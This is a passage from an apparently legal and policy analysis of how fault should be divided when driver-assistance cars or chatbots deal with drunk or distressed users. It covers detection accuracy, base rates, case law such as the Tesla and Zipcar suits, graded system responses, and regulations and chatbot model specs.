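Courts could ask about cause and fault separately. Before assigning any percentage, jurors would decide whether a sober, attentive driver would have avoided the harm. If not, the user's share would be zero, however drunk he was. In Alicke's study, though, dislike affected judgements about cause, so a separate question may not help jurors who already know about the drinking. A judge could hold the trial in two stages and keep the blood test for the second, since jurors can decide the causal question knowing only what the driver did and how much time a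 sober person would have had. The trial would take longer, and some witnesses would have to testify twice.

Separate questions help jurors to rank the parties, but they also fail to produce consistent percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused the harm and the answers were worse for one of them, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the answers were identical, the two shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons.

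In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal set standard reductions for people hurt while not wearing a seat belt. They lose 25% of their damages if a belt would have prevented the injury, 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe, and nothing if it would have made no difference. A court could write a similar scale for drivers who ignore an alert or use driver assistance while drunk. It would protect the drunk driver in the steering example, because the reduction would depend on how much difference his lapse made. But driver monitoring improves every few years, while seat belts barely change, so a scale based on today's cars could soon be too harsh on users or too lenient on makers. It would also need many categories to distinguish a momentary glance from a long habit, and lawyers would argue over those categories.

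Legislators could also limit jurors' discretion, as Widen and Koopman's ten-second rule would, or require jurors to add the AI's share of the blame to the company's. Such an instruction would be easy to give and would keep blame assigned to the AI from reducing the company's share, the effect that Nguyen and colleagues found. It would also come close to strict liability, since a company would pay for errors that no reasonable care could have prevented. Having judges decide would help less, given how the judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study treated the self-driving taxi.

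Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect the user's share from the company, so it would matter less if jurors had shifted blame from the AI to a user with no money. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could burden small firms and slow them down. It also would not help victims who were assigned the AI's share of the blame, as happened in about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI.

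## Whether detecting impairment raises the maker's share

If a car's software had good evidence that the driver was drunk and kept steering for him, a jury will probably blame the carmaker more. Under the old rule of last clear chance, that evidence might have made the company liable for the whole loss. Under comparative fault, it can only raise the company's percentage. The size of the increase should depend on how reliable the evidence was and on how the law treats a company that chose not to collect any.

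### What sensors can measure

Alcohol is the easiest impairment to detect because it leaves a chemical trace. Courts often order convicted drunk drivers to fit an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The US government and carmakers have also funded research on sensors that a sober driver would barely notice. One draws in air near the driver's face and measures its alcohol and carbon dioxide, using the carbon dioxide level to tell how much cabin air has diluted the breath. Another shines near-infrared light into a fingertip and estimates blood alcohol from the light that returns. Neither detects fatigue or a stroke, and a breath sensor could mistake a drunk passenger's breath for the driver's.

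Cameras and steering sensors measure behaviour. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time that the driver's eyelids are at least 80% closed. Cameras judge distraction from the direction of the head and eyes, so they can miss a driver who holds a phone in line with the road, as probably happened in Philadelphia. Steering software looks for a driver who stops making small corrections and then makes large, late ones.

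In a 2010 study for NHTSA, John Lee, Dary Fiorentino and colleagues had 108 people drive a simulator sober and after drinking. Their algorithms identified the drunk drivers with 73% to 86% accuracy, about as well as a police officer's roadside sobriety test. The people in the study were steering, but when driver assistance steers, the driver's own corrections mostly disappear, so a monitor for a hands-free system has to rely on a camera or a chemical sensor.

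Voice assistants could use speech to detect intoxication. In 2023 Brian Suffoletto and colleagues recorded 18 adults reading tongue twisters before and after drinking, and their software identified intoxication with 98% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the method works. In a 2011 research competition that used recordings from many more speakers, the best entry averaged only about 70% accuracy across sober and drunk speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

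### Detecting distress in a chat

A chatbot company has no equivalent of a blood test for impairment. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that even the clinicians it recruited agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply to a distressed user was good.

The same document estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. If the percentages had not changed, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some people in both groups.

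These estimates come from imperfect detection. OpenAI warns that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and nobody corrected for it, false flags would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%.

Independent testers have mostly measured how chatbots respond, which only partly tests detection. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

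Alerts to parents are a more direct test of detection. Testers for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). The overall count was two alerts across 450 prompts, according to the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

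OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a family links its accounts, so most of the tests might have ended before they were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters). Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and not all of them describe an emergency. OpenAI's point about delays is a limited defence, since a parent may have just switched on the alerts because of a crisis that week.

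### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of drivers are impaired, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 drivers, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 who are impaired and 4,950 of the 99,000 who are not. Only about 15% of its alarms would be right.

Reducing false alarms does far more to make a detector's alarms reliable than catching more impaired drivers does. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 drivers are impaired. If the detector caught all of them but also flagged 5% of the others, only 17% of its alarms would be right. If it caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 90% would be right.

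| Share of people impaired | Wrongly flags 5% | Wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (suicidal planning among weekly ChatGPT users) | 3% of alarms right | 57% of alarms right |
| 1% (the example above) | 15% | 90% |
| 10% (perhaps a road near bars at 2 a.m.) | 67% | 99% |

All the rows in the table assume that the detector catches 90% of impaired people. The time and place of a trip matter because the same alarm is much stronger evidence of impairment at 2 a.m. than on the school run. Requiring a second alarm also helps. It would cut false flags from 5% to 0.25% if the alarms were independent, but the real reduction is smaller because a driver with a drooping eyelid will trigger the same camera every time.

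OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, saying that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, just as an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Predicting what a person will do is even harder. In a 2019 review, Bradley Belsher and colleagues found that in most of the suicide prediction models they examined, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high risk later died by suicide.

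With enough staff, human review can remove many false alarms. At the better error rate in the table, 900 million weekly users would produce about 2.1 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 4,400 full-time reviewers. It presumably sends only the most serious cases to people, which would greatly reduce the workload but also catch fewer cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

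An alarm doesn't prove that a company knew its user was impaired. If a flagged driver has a 15% chance of being drunk, he is more likely to be sober. But he is fifteen times as likely to be drunk as the average driver, and that may be enough to require a simple response, such as an extra check. Jurors may find it hard to weigh the alarm fairly, because they will see the one that was followed by a crash but not the thousands that weren't.

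### The bar and the drunk customer

Courts have long faced a similar question about people who sell alcohol. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable to the people he later injures, under what is called "dram shop" liability. In Texas, the victim must show that when the bar served the customer, it was apparent to the bar that he was so obviously intoxicated that he was a clear danger to himself and others.

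In *F.F.P. Operating Partners v. Duenez* (2007), the Supreme Court of Texas held that jurors must divide responsibility between a seller of alcohol and the drunk customer. A seller that knew the customer was drunk therefore bears part of the loss, but is not responsible for everything the customer did. Comparative fault would treat a carmaker the same way if its system had detected that the driver was drunk.

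States disagree about whether a bar should pay at all. Since 1978, California law has treated drinking the alcohol, not serving it, as the legal cause of any resulting injuries, with an exception for sellers who serve obviously drunk minors. In *Knighten v. Sam's Parking Valet* (1988), a California Court of Appeal case, a couple injured by a drunk driver sued the restaurant that served her and the valet service that returned her car. The trial court dismissed both claims.

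Like the valet, a carmaker is dealing with a car that belongs to the driver. But the carmaker can use its software to keep driver assistance from switching on, which the valet could not do. Withholding a convenience feature for one trip interferes with an owner's rights much less than keeping his car.

### The Texas officers' suit

Five Texas police officers hit by a Tesla in February 2021 sued Tesla and Pappas Restaurants in Harris County. They said staff at a Pappasito's Cantina run by Pappas had served the driver too much alcohol. They asked for between $1 million and $20 million, according to Police Magazine. They claimed that the car had failed to detect four stopped vehicles, six people and a police dog (Southeast Texas Record's *Police officers struck by Telsa on autopilot claim negligence*).

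The Wall Street Journal later obtained video and data from the car. Autoblog's *Tesla driver plowed into police car despite 150 warnings from Autopilot* (2023) reports that Autopilot warned the driver 150 times in 34 minutes to take control, and that the car was going 54 mph when it hit a police vehicle that had its lights flashing. CarExpert's *Watch this Tesla driver ignore Autopilot alerts before crash* reports that Autopilot detected the stopped vehicle only 2.5 seconds before impact.

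The warnings help both sides. Jalopnik's *Tesla Alerted Driver 150 Times To Take The Wheel* reports Tesla's position that the driver was responsible, and the 150 warnings make it hard for him to claim that he wasn't told to pay attention. The officers could answer that the same warnings gave Tesla's software strong evidence that he was unfit to supervise it.

The reminders were also unusually frequent. If the car averaged 70 mph, it covered about 40 miles in those 34 minutes, which works out to about 3,800 reminders per 1,000 miles. In the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers set off 331 first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles in their fourth week. The comparison is rough, because the cars, the roads and perhaps the kinds of reminder differed. But a rate more than ten times the usual one is evidence that something was wrong, even in a car that had no camera facing the driver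 and could not tell drunkenness from carelessness. Tesla could have used that evidence without a new sensor, by counting the reminders.

The restaurant and Tesla could each blame the other. The restaurant's staff could see the driver but had no way to stop the car. Tesla's software could end the driving assistance, although it could judge his condition only from his responses. A Texas jury could assign each a share of the responsibility, and under the state's rules neither would owe more than its share unless the jury found it more than 50% responsible.

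In November 2025, the case was due to go to trial soon unless Tesla settled, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles another lawsuit over Autopilot crash, 4th since losing first trial*. Days earlier, Tesla had settled a similar case in the same county. James Tran's Model Y had hit a stationary police vehicle in 2020, and Tesla's lawyers alleged that he had been drinking at a casino and had dozed off. The terms are confidential, so the settlement shows only that Tesla preferred not to face a jury, even though it had accused the driver of drinking.

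### Why Zipcar did not have to check

A California case involved Zipcar, which rents cars by the hour through an app and had set up its business so that nobody saw the customer. On the night of March 31, 2020, a student at the University of California, Davis, drank at a party he was hosting and used the app to reserve a car for midnight. He unlocked it with his membership card and hit a tree less than ten minutes later, leaving his passenger, Mauricio Tavares, paraplegic. About an hour after the crash, the driver's alcohol level was still above the legal limit. He testified that he would not have reserved the car if Zipcar had had a way to check whether he seemed impaired.

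Tavares sued Zipcar for negligent entrustment, claiming that it should have known the driver was unfit, not that it actually knew. He argued that a clerk at a rental counter would have noticed, and that a company should not escape the duty by removing the clerk. The California Court of Appeal ruled against him in *Tavares v. Zipcar, Inc.* on January 30, 2026.

The judges accepted that a traditional rental firm is liable if it hands the keys to a customer who shows obvious signs of drunkenness, because its staff have an opportunity to observe the customer. They said that renting out a car does not by itself create a duty to investigate. State law had also exempted app-based rental companies from having to inspect the driver's licence at the time of rental. The judges concluded that the legislature must have meant to exempt these companies from judging whether the renter appears impaired as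 well.

That inference is open to question. A licence check and a sobriety check serve different purposes, and lawmakers could have wanted to drop the first without thinking about the second. The judges answered that if they had misread the statute, the legislature could clarify it.

Tavares also argued that Zipcar should have fitted its cars with a device to screen for impairment. The judges again found no duty. California law lists the circumstances in which a rental company may use electronic surveillance in its cars, and detecting drunk drivers is not among them.

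The ruling protects carmakers less than it may seem to. It rests on statutes about rental companies, and the judges did not address the general policy factors that California courts use to limit a duty of care, such as foreseeability and the burden of precautions. Negligent entrustment also depends on owning the car, and a carmaker usually no longer owns it. A victim would more naturally sue the carmaker over a defective design, and that claim does not require the company to have known anything about the driver.

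### The reward for not looking

If only actual knowledge created a duty, a maker would gain by staying ignorant. In the earlier example, drunk users of 100,000 cars cause $50 million of harm, and a $10 million monitor prevents $30 million of it. Suppose the monitor flagged the driver in $15 million of the remaining $20 million, and juries assign the maker 40% of the fault whenever it owed a duty.

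| What creates a duty | Maker's cost without the monitor | Maker's cost with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knew | $0 | $10 million + $6 million = $16 million |
| The maker knew or should have known | $20 million | $10 million + $6 million = $16 million |

Under the first rule, the maker saves $16 million by not monitoring for impairment, although society loses $20 million. Under the second, monitoring saves the maker $4 million. Monitoring costs the same under both rules, so the maker's incentive changes only because the second rule makes it pay for not looking. Even then, the incentive is weak if juries are lenient. If the maker's share of the blame were below about 29%, leaving out the monitor would be cheaper under either rule.

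The "should have known" standard needs limits, or companies would have to investigate everything. California courts have mostly found those limits in statutes. In *McKenna v. Beesley* (2021), which the Zipcar judges discussed, a car's owner had let an unlicensed driver use it without checking for a licence. Because the law required a reasonable effort to check, the court held that jurors could treat the owner as having known that the driver was unfit. A law requiring detection equipment would presumably have a similar effect on carmakers. Without such a law, a court has to decide whether a reasonable maker would have checked for impairment.

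The maker's share depends partly on how well it understood the danger in general. Carmakers can't claim to be surprised by drunk drivers, since the NTSB has issued nearly 150 safety recommendations on impaired driving since 1968. This general knowledge supports a claim that the design lacked a safeguard. Evidence about a particular user supports the often more damaging claim that the company could have acted in that case and did not. Tesla's records of George McGee's 23 strikeouts were evidence of this kind.

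In chatbot cases, what a company knew can differ from what it should have known. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. That choice would help OpenAI under a rule of actual knowledge, but if the rule also covered what the company should have known, the families could argue that a company able to search for fraud could have searched for suicidal users too.

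The Raines' original complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the detection worked, and the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next. OpenAI could say that no person read the flags. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, but they have less experience with scores that software logged and nobody read. If unread scores didn't count as knowledge, companies would again have an incentive not to look, because they could build a detector and avoid reading its output.

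The law could also give some protection to a company that checks carefully for impairment. Texas shields a bar's owner from liability for a server's mistake if the owner required staff to take an approved training course, the server took it, and the owner did not encourage the violation. A similar rule could protect an AI system's maker if its detector met a published error standard and the maker followed an agreed procedure after each alarm. But a company might buy the approved detector and stop improving it, much as a bar could send its staff on the course and never check whether they applied it.

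### Privacy and false accusations

Checking for impairment burdens users who are not impaired. With a 5% false alarm rate, an owner who makes 1,000 sober trips would be wrongly flagged about 50 times. At 0.1%, it would happen about once. Some people would be wrongly flagged far more often, such as a driver whose speech is slurred after a stroke, or a novelist whose chats are full of violence. A court that punishes every missed case and ignores every false alarm would push makers toward overly sensitive detectors.

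A false alarm that triggers an extra reminder is a nuisance to the user, but one that leads to a police report can harm someone for years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and gave no breakdown of them. That is very few compared with 900 million weekly users, but without a breakdown nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people it reported were dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people can appeal a ban and that serious cases are investigated in more detail first.

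Privacy is the best reason not to look for signs of impairment, and California's limits on surveillance in rental cars show that lawmakers take it seriously. People in distress may also say less if they expect a stranger to read their messages, which would make them harder to help. But a company's own practices can undermine the argument. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive and personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models. A company that accepts this intrusion to improve its product can't easily argue that reading a conversation to protect the user is too intrusive.

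The privacy objection is weaker for sensors that keep their results inside the car. A breath sensor that stops driver assistance from switching on doesn't need to store or share its reading. But deleting the reading would destroy evidence that a victim might need after a crash, and would let the maker choose what a jury could later learn. One compromise is to store the reading only when the car crashes, as event data recorders already do with speed and braking.

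## What a system should do when its user seems impaired

An alarm that is right only 15% of the time may justify asking a driver a question, but not calling the police. The maker has to decide how strongly its system should respond to signs of impairment, and a jury may later judge that decision. A response that is too weak can leave a drunk driver on the road, while an overly strong one can strand a sober driver or create a new danger.

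### The range of responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | Gain if the user is impaired | Harm if he isn't | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the wording | Short, plain messages are easier to follow | Almost none, unless the tone is patronising | Any sign of impairment |
| Warn | He may stop in time | Annoyance, and he may start to ignore warnings | Weak evidence and some danger |
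| Ask or check | The system gets better evidence | A few seconds and some embarrassment | Weak evidence before a risky step |
| Limit risky functions | He loses the most dangerous options and keeps the rest | He loses a convenience | Moderate evidence, if the function itself adds to the danger |
| Refuse or delay | He has time to recover | He may miss a deadline or be stranded | Good evidence, and harm that is serious or hard to undo |
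| Bring in another person | Somebody can go and see him | Lost privacy or a false accusation | Strong evidence of serious danger, preferably with his earlier consent |
| Take over or stop safely | The system protects people when he can't | The system may cause an accident | He can't respond, or others are in immediate danger, and intervening is safer than carrying on |

Weak evidence of impairment is enough to justify the mildest responses, because they do little harm if the system is wrong. In 2008 Google added an optional Gmail feature called Mail Goggles, which made people solve arithmetic problems before sending email late on weekend nights. It went by the time and didn't try to detect drinking. Asking users about their state also seems safe, even when the subject is suicide. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of asking people about suicide, and none found a significant increase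 in suicidal thoughts.

Stronger responses can work on people who ignore warnings, but often only while the measures are in place. Randy Elder and colleagues found in a 2011 review that ignition interlocks cut re-arrests for drunk driving by a median of 67% while the devices were installed. After the devices were removed, the drivers were re-arrested no less often than other offenders.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software flags a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and can send the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. Getting the user's consent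 in advance addresses much of the privacy objection. But an hour can be too long in a crisis, and the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate.

### Weighing the response against the evidence

To choose a response, a designer can compare what it would achieve if the user is impaired with what it would cost him if he isn't. Let p be the probability that he is impaired. Let B be the harm the response would prevent in that case, minus any harm it would cause, and let C be its cost to him if he is unimpaired. The response is worthwhile if:

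p × B > (1 − p) × C

Severity and reversibility both affect B and C, since a loss the user can undo in the morning is smaller than one he can't. If two responses do about equally well, the system should choose the one easier to reverse.

The formula alone would let a system overrule anyone whose choices seemed to risk large losses, so the system also needs a limit based on whether other people are in danger. If only the user is at risk, and his life is not in immediate danger, the system should do no more than impose a check or delay that he can eventually get past. If other people are at risk, the system may override him, because he can't accept the risk on their behalf.

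### The drunk driver

Suppose a car has to decide whether to let its driver set off. In its 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2023 at about $165 billion, and cites estimates of 127 million alcohol-impaired driving episodes in 2020 and 227 billion driving trips a year. On those figures, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver, and each drunk trip costs society about $1,300 on average.

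Suppose also that blocking a sober driver costs him $50, counting the taxi and the delay. If a detector catches 90% of drunk drivers but wrongly flags 5% of sober ones, only about 1% of its alarms will be right. Blocking would then prevent about $13 of harm per alarm and cost about $50, so the car should only ask for a second test. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sober drivers, about a third of its alarms would be right, and blocking would prevent about $435 of harm per alarm and cost about $33.

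These sums are right only if a blocked driver stays off the road. The $50 is also an average, and it is far too low for someone fleeing a violent partner. A designer could add an emergency override that lets a blocked driver use the car at a limited speed. Some drunk drivers would abuse it, but they would be less dangerous than at full speed.

The choice is harder once the car is on the motorway, because switching off driver assistance would leave a drunk man steering. If he is still responding, it would probably be safer for the car to keep steering, slow down, direct him to the next exit and refuse to move again once he has parked. If he isn't responding, the car has to stop by itself.

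Carmakers may object that a car that protects drunk drivers will encourage people to rely on it. That is a real drawback, but the company could penalize drivers after the trip, when doing so no longer endangers anyone, for example by withdrawing the feature for several months.

### The large payment

At 1 a.m. a man asks an AI assistant to send $20,000 to someone he met that evening, who has offered him a share in a business. His message is full of typing errors. Suppose this means there is a 20% chance that he is drunk. If he is, suppose there is a 10% chance that he will regret the payment and be unable to get the money back, an expected loss of $2,000. Holding the payment until morning would then prevent $400 of loss on average. If the delay costs a sober user $20 of inconvenience, its average cost is $16, so the assistant should wait.

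What the assistant should do depends on the details. If a user who seems impaired wants to book a hotel room that he can cancel, he has little to lose, and the assistant need only repeat the price and ask him to confirm. If he is paying a deposit due within the hour and would lose $1,000 by missing the deadline, a delay would cost him $800 on average, so the assistant should check the details with him and pay.

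Refusing altogether would do little more good than delaying, because the user will probably be sober by morning and nobody else is at risk. If the money came from a joint account, the assistant could ask the other account holder.

OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe agents that can buy things with a user's stored card once the user approves. This approval step protects the user from the agent's mistakes, but a drunk user will probably approve his own mistakes. A system could instead delay the purchase, as banks already do with some payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

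A seller may also have a reason to wait. In American contract law, a drunk person can usually cancel a contract if the other side had reason to know that he couldn't understand it or act reasonably. If a company both runs the assistant and sells the goods, its own detector could give it reason to know.

### A car that stops in a live lane

Driver-assistance systems usually respond in stages. General Motors' Super Cruise flashes a light on the steering wheel, then turns it red and gives a spoken instruction to take over. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on and contacts an emergency adviser. Engineers call this last stage a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Many systems also have a lockout, such as Tesla's strikeout, that keeps the driver from switching the feature back on.

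A lockout suits a distracted driver, who can drive properly once he puts his phone away, but it suits a drunk driver much less well because it leaves him to do all the driving.

Stopping the car can also be dangerous. At about 2 a.m. on April 24, 2026, Florida troopers found a woman unresponsive at the wheel of a Tesla in the middle lane of Interstate 75 near Sarasota. Autopilot had slowed and stopped the car there because she had not reacted to a series of alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI* (2026). Trooper Kenn Watson called the situation "extremely dangerous". According to 93Q Country, a radio station, he said that she was more than twice over the alcohol limit and had assumed the Tesla would get her home safely. Police charged her with driving under the influence.

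The stop probably prevented something worse, as Guessing Headlights' *Florida Woman Finds Out Her Tesla Isn’t a Designated Driver* argues, but it left her car stopped in a live lane, the kind of hazard that both BlueCruise cars hit in 2024. If one company's cars stop in live lanes and another's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, each company can call its own choice reasonable.

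Whether the car should stop or carry on depends on how well it drives unsupervised. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a system misses a serious hazard on one trip in 1,000, so that finishing the journey with nobody watching carries about the same chance of a crash. Stopping in the lane is safer only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 such stops end in a collision, which is far from certain on a dark interstate. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder would probably be safer than either. Since 2017, Volkswagen has sold cars that can move towards the slow lane before stopping, if the traffic behind allows it.

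If another car had hit the Tesla, the woman's drinking and the place where the car stopped would both have helped cause the crash. Her share of the blame would have been large, but Tesla could not have called the stop unforeseeable, because it had designed the car to stop that way.

The safeguard also activates only when the driver doesn't respond. In August 2026 an Arizona trooper arrested a Tesla driver for driving under the influence after the car went down the shoulder of Interstate 10 at nearly 80 mph, past an active construction zone. The driver blamed the self-driving technology, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI* (2026). That may have been an excuse, but a drunk driver who can still nudge the wheel or look ahead when prompted may never trigger a stop.

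### What the law requires of cars

Under the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, every new car sold since July 2024 must warn a drowsy driver, and every new car sold since July 2026 must also warn a distracted one. The drowsiness system has to work above 70 km/h. The distraction system must react when the driver has looked away, typically down towards a phone, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds. Carmakers must also make it easy to fit an alcohol interlock in new cars, but they don't have to include one.

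None of these rules requires the car to slow down or to detect alcohol. To protect privacy, the regulation also forbids makers to keep or share the data from these warning systems, and the car must delete the data immediately after use. A victim in Europe may therefore be unable to prove that a car's camera showed its driver was drowsy.

A separate United Nations regulation, which Europe has applied since 2024, covers Level 2 systems. These systems must escalate their warnings, respond if the driver stays unresponsive, and become unavailable for the rest of the trip if the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention.

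The United States has a more ambitious law but no rule to carry it out. Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act told NHTSA to require new cars to detect drivers who are impaired or over the alcohol limit, and to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The detection must be passive, requiring no action from the driver. NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, and the agency's February 2026 report gave no date for a rule.

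NHTSA said it had found no technology on the market that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It also estimated that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. Based on the agency's own figure of 227 billion trips, there would be about 227 million mistakes if the system made a decision on every trip. If all of these were wrongly blocked trips costing $50 each, the total would be about $11 billion, against $165 billion for the deaths. The agency's caution is easier to defend as a judgement about what drivers would tolerate than as a comparison of costs.

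The agency, like the test above, treats parked and moving cars differently. It thinks keeping a drunk driver from setting off is likely to work, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences".

Opponents call the law a "kill switch" mandate. They fear surveillance, false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). On January 22, 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to stop funding the rule. A bill to repeal the requirement was still in committee when CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* appeared. Until there is a rule, a victim can't argue that a carmaker broke the law by leaving out a detector and must instead prove that a reasonable company would have fitted one.

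### What chatbot makers tell their models to do

The rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their chatbots deal mainly with distress and vulnerability, so a drunk user mostly falls under the general principles.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, prefers judgement to fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether the person consented and how vulnerable they are. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect their decision. Claude should be more careful in consumer apps, where users are more likely to be vulnerable. If someone's life is at risk, it should always point them to emergency services, even if the business using Claude has restricted what it may discuss.

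The company also suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best single policy for all of them. Suppose the message is "I've had four drinks, am I OK to drive?" Some senders will be under the limit, but Claude can't tell which, and wrongly saying yes could get someone killed. The best policy is to advise all of them not to drive, even though those under the limit may have to pay for a taxi.

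Anthropic thinks most people would agree that if a user gives false information to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the user. That is fair when the user is sober, but less fair when a suicidal person claims to be a nurse, because the crisis may have caused the lie.

OpenAI relies more on fixed limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. In October 2025 the company extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should now acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing false beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule that the assistant should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. Teenagers get stronger protection. In December 2025, OpenAI's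 *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* added that the assistant should encourage them to find help offline and urge them to contact emergency services if the danger is imminent.

OpenAI asks agents that act on a user's behalf to avoid irreversible actions where they can. That supports holding the $20,000 payment, although OpenAI also tells them to balance this caution against finishing the task quickly.

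A fixed rule is easier to enforce in court because a jury can see whether the chatbot broke it. A list of factors can cover more situations, including drunkenness, but showing that a company applied the list badly is harder.

### SB 243 and other chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, they must report every year how many crisis referrals they made.

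Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law adds to existing duties rather than replacing them, so a company that complies can still face other claims. A family could argue, for example, that referring the user to a crisis service was not enough. The law sets no procedure for a user who is drunk, manic or psychotic but doesn't mention suicide or self-harm.

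Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and to remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Illinois banned companies from offering AI as therapy in August 2025. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm, but its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include drunkenness.

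Another California law, AB 316, prevents companies from defending a lawsuit by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the user was partly at fault.

### How models respond in tests

Chatbots usually recognise an obvious emergency. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question was. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they didn't reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk, where a person's state of mind matters most.

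Context can change what a question means. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots questions that would have sounded harmless if the user hadn't first mentioned losing a job, and some chatbots just supplied the facts. Across their tests of several mental health conditions, the models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists.

Long conversations have been harder for AI models than single messages. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages about suicide or self-harm, but in 86% of longer conversations. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer conversations.

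OpenAI reported similar progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It said that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 responded as intended in 92% of difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. Each company wrote its own tests and definition of a good answer, so their scores aren't comparable.

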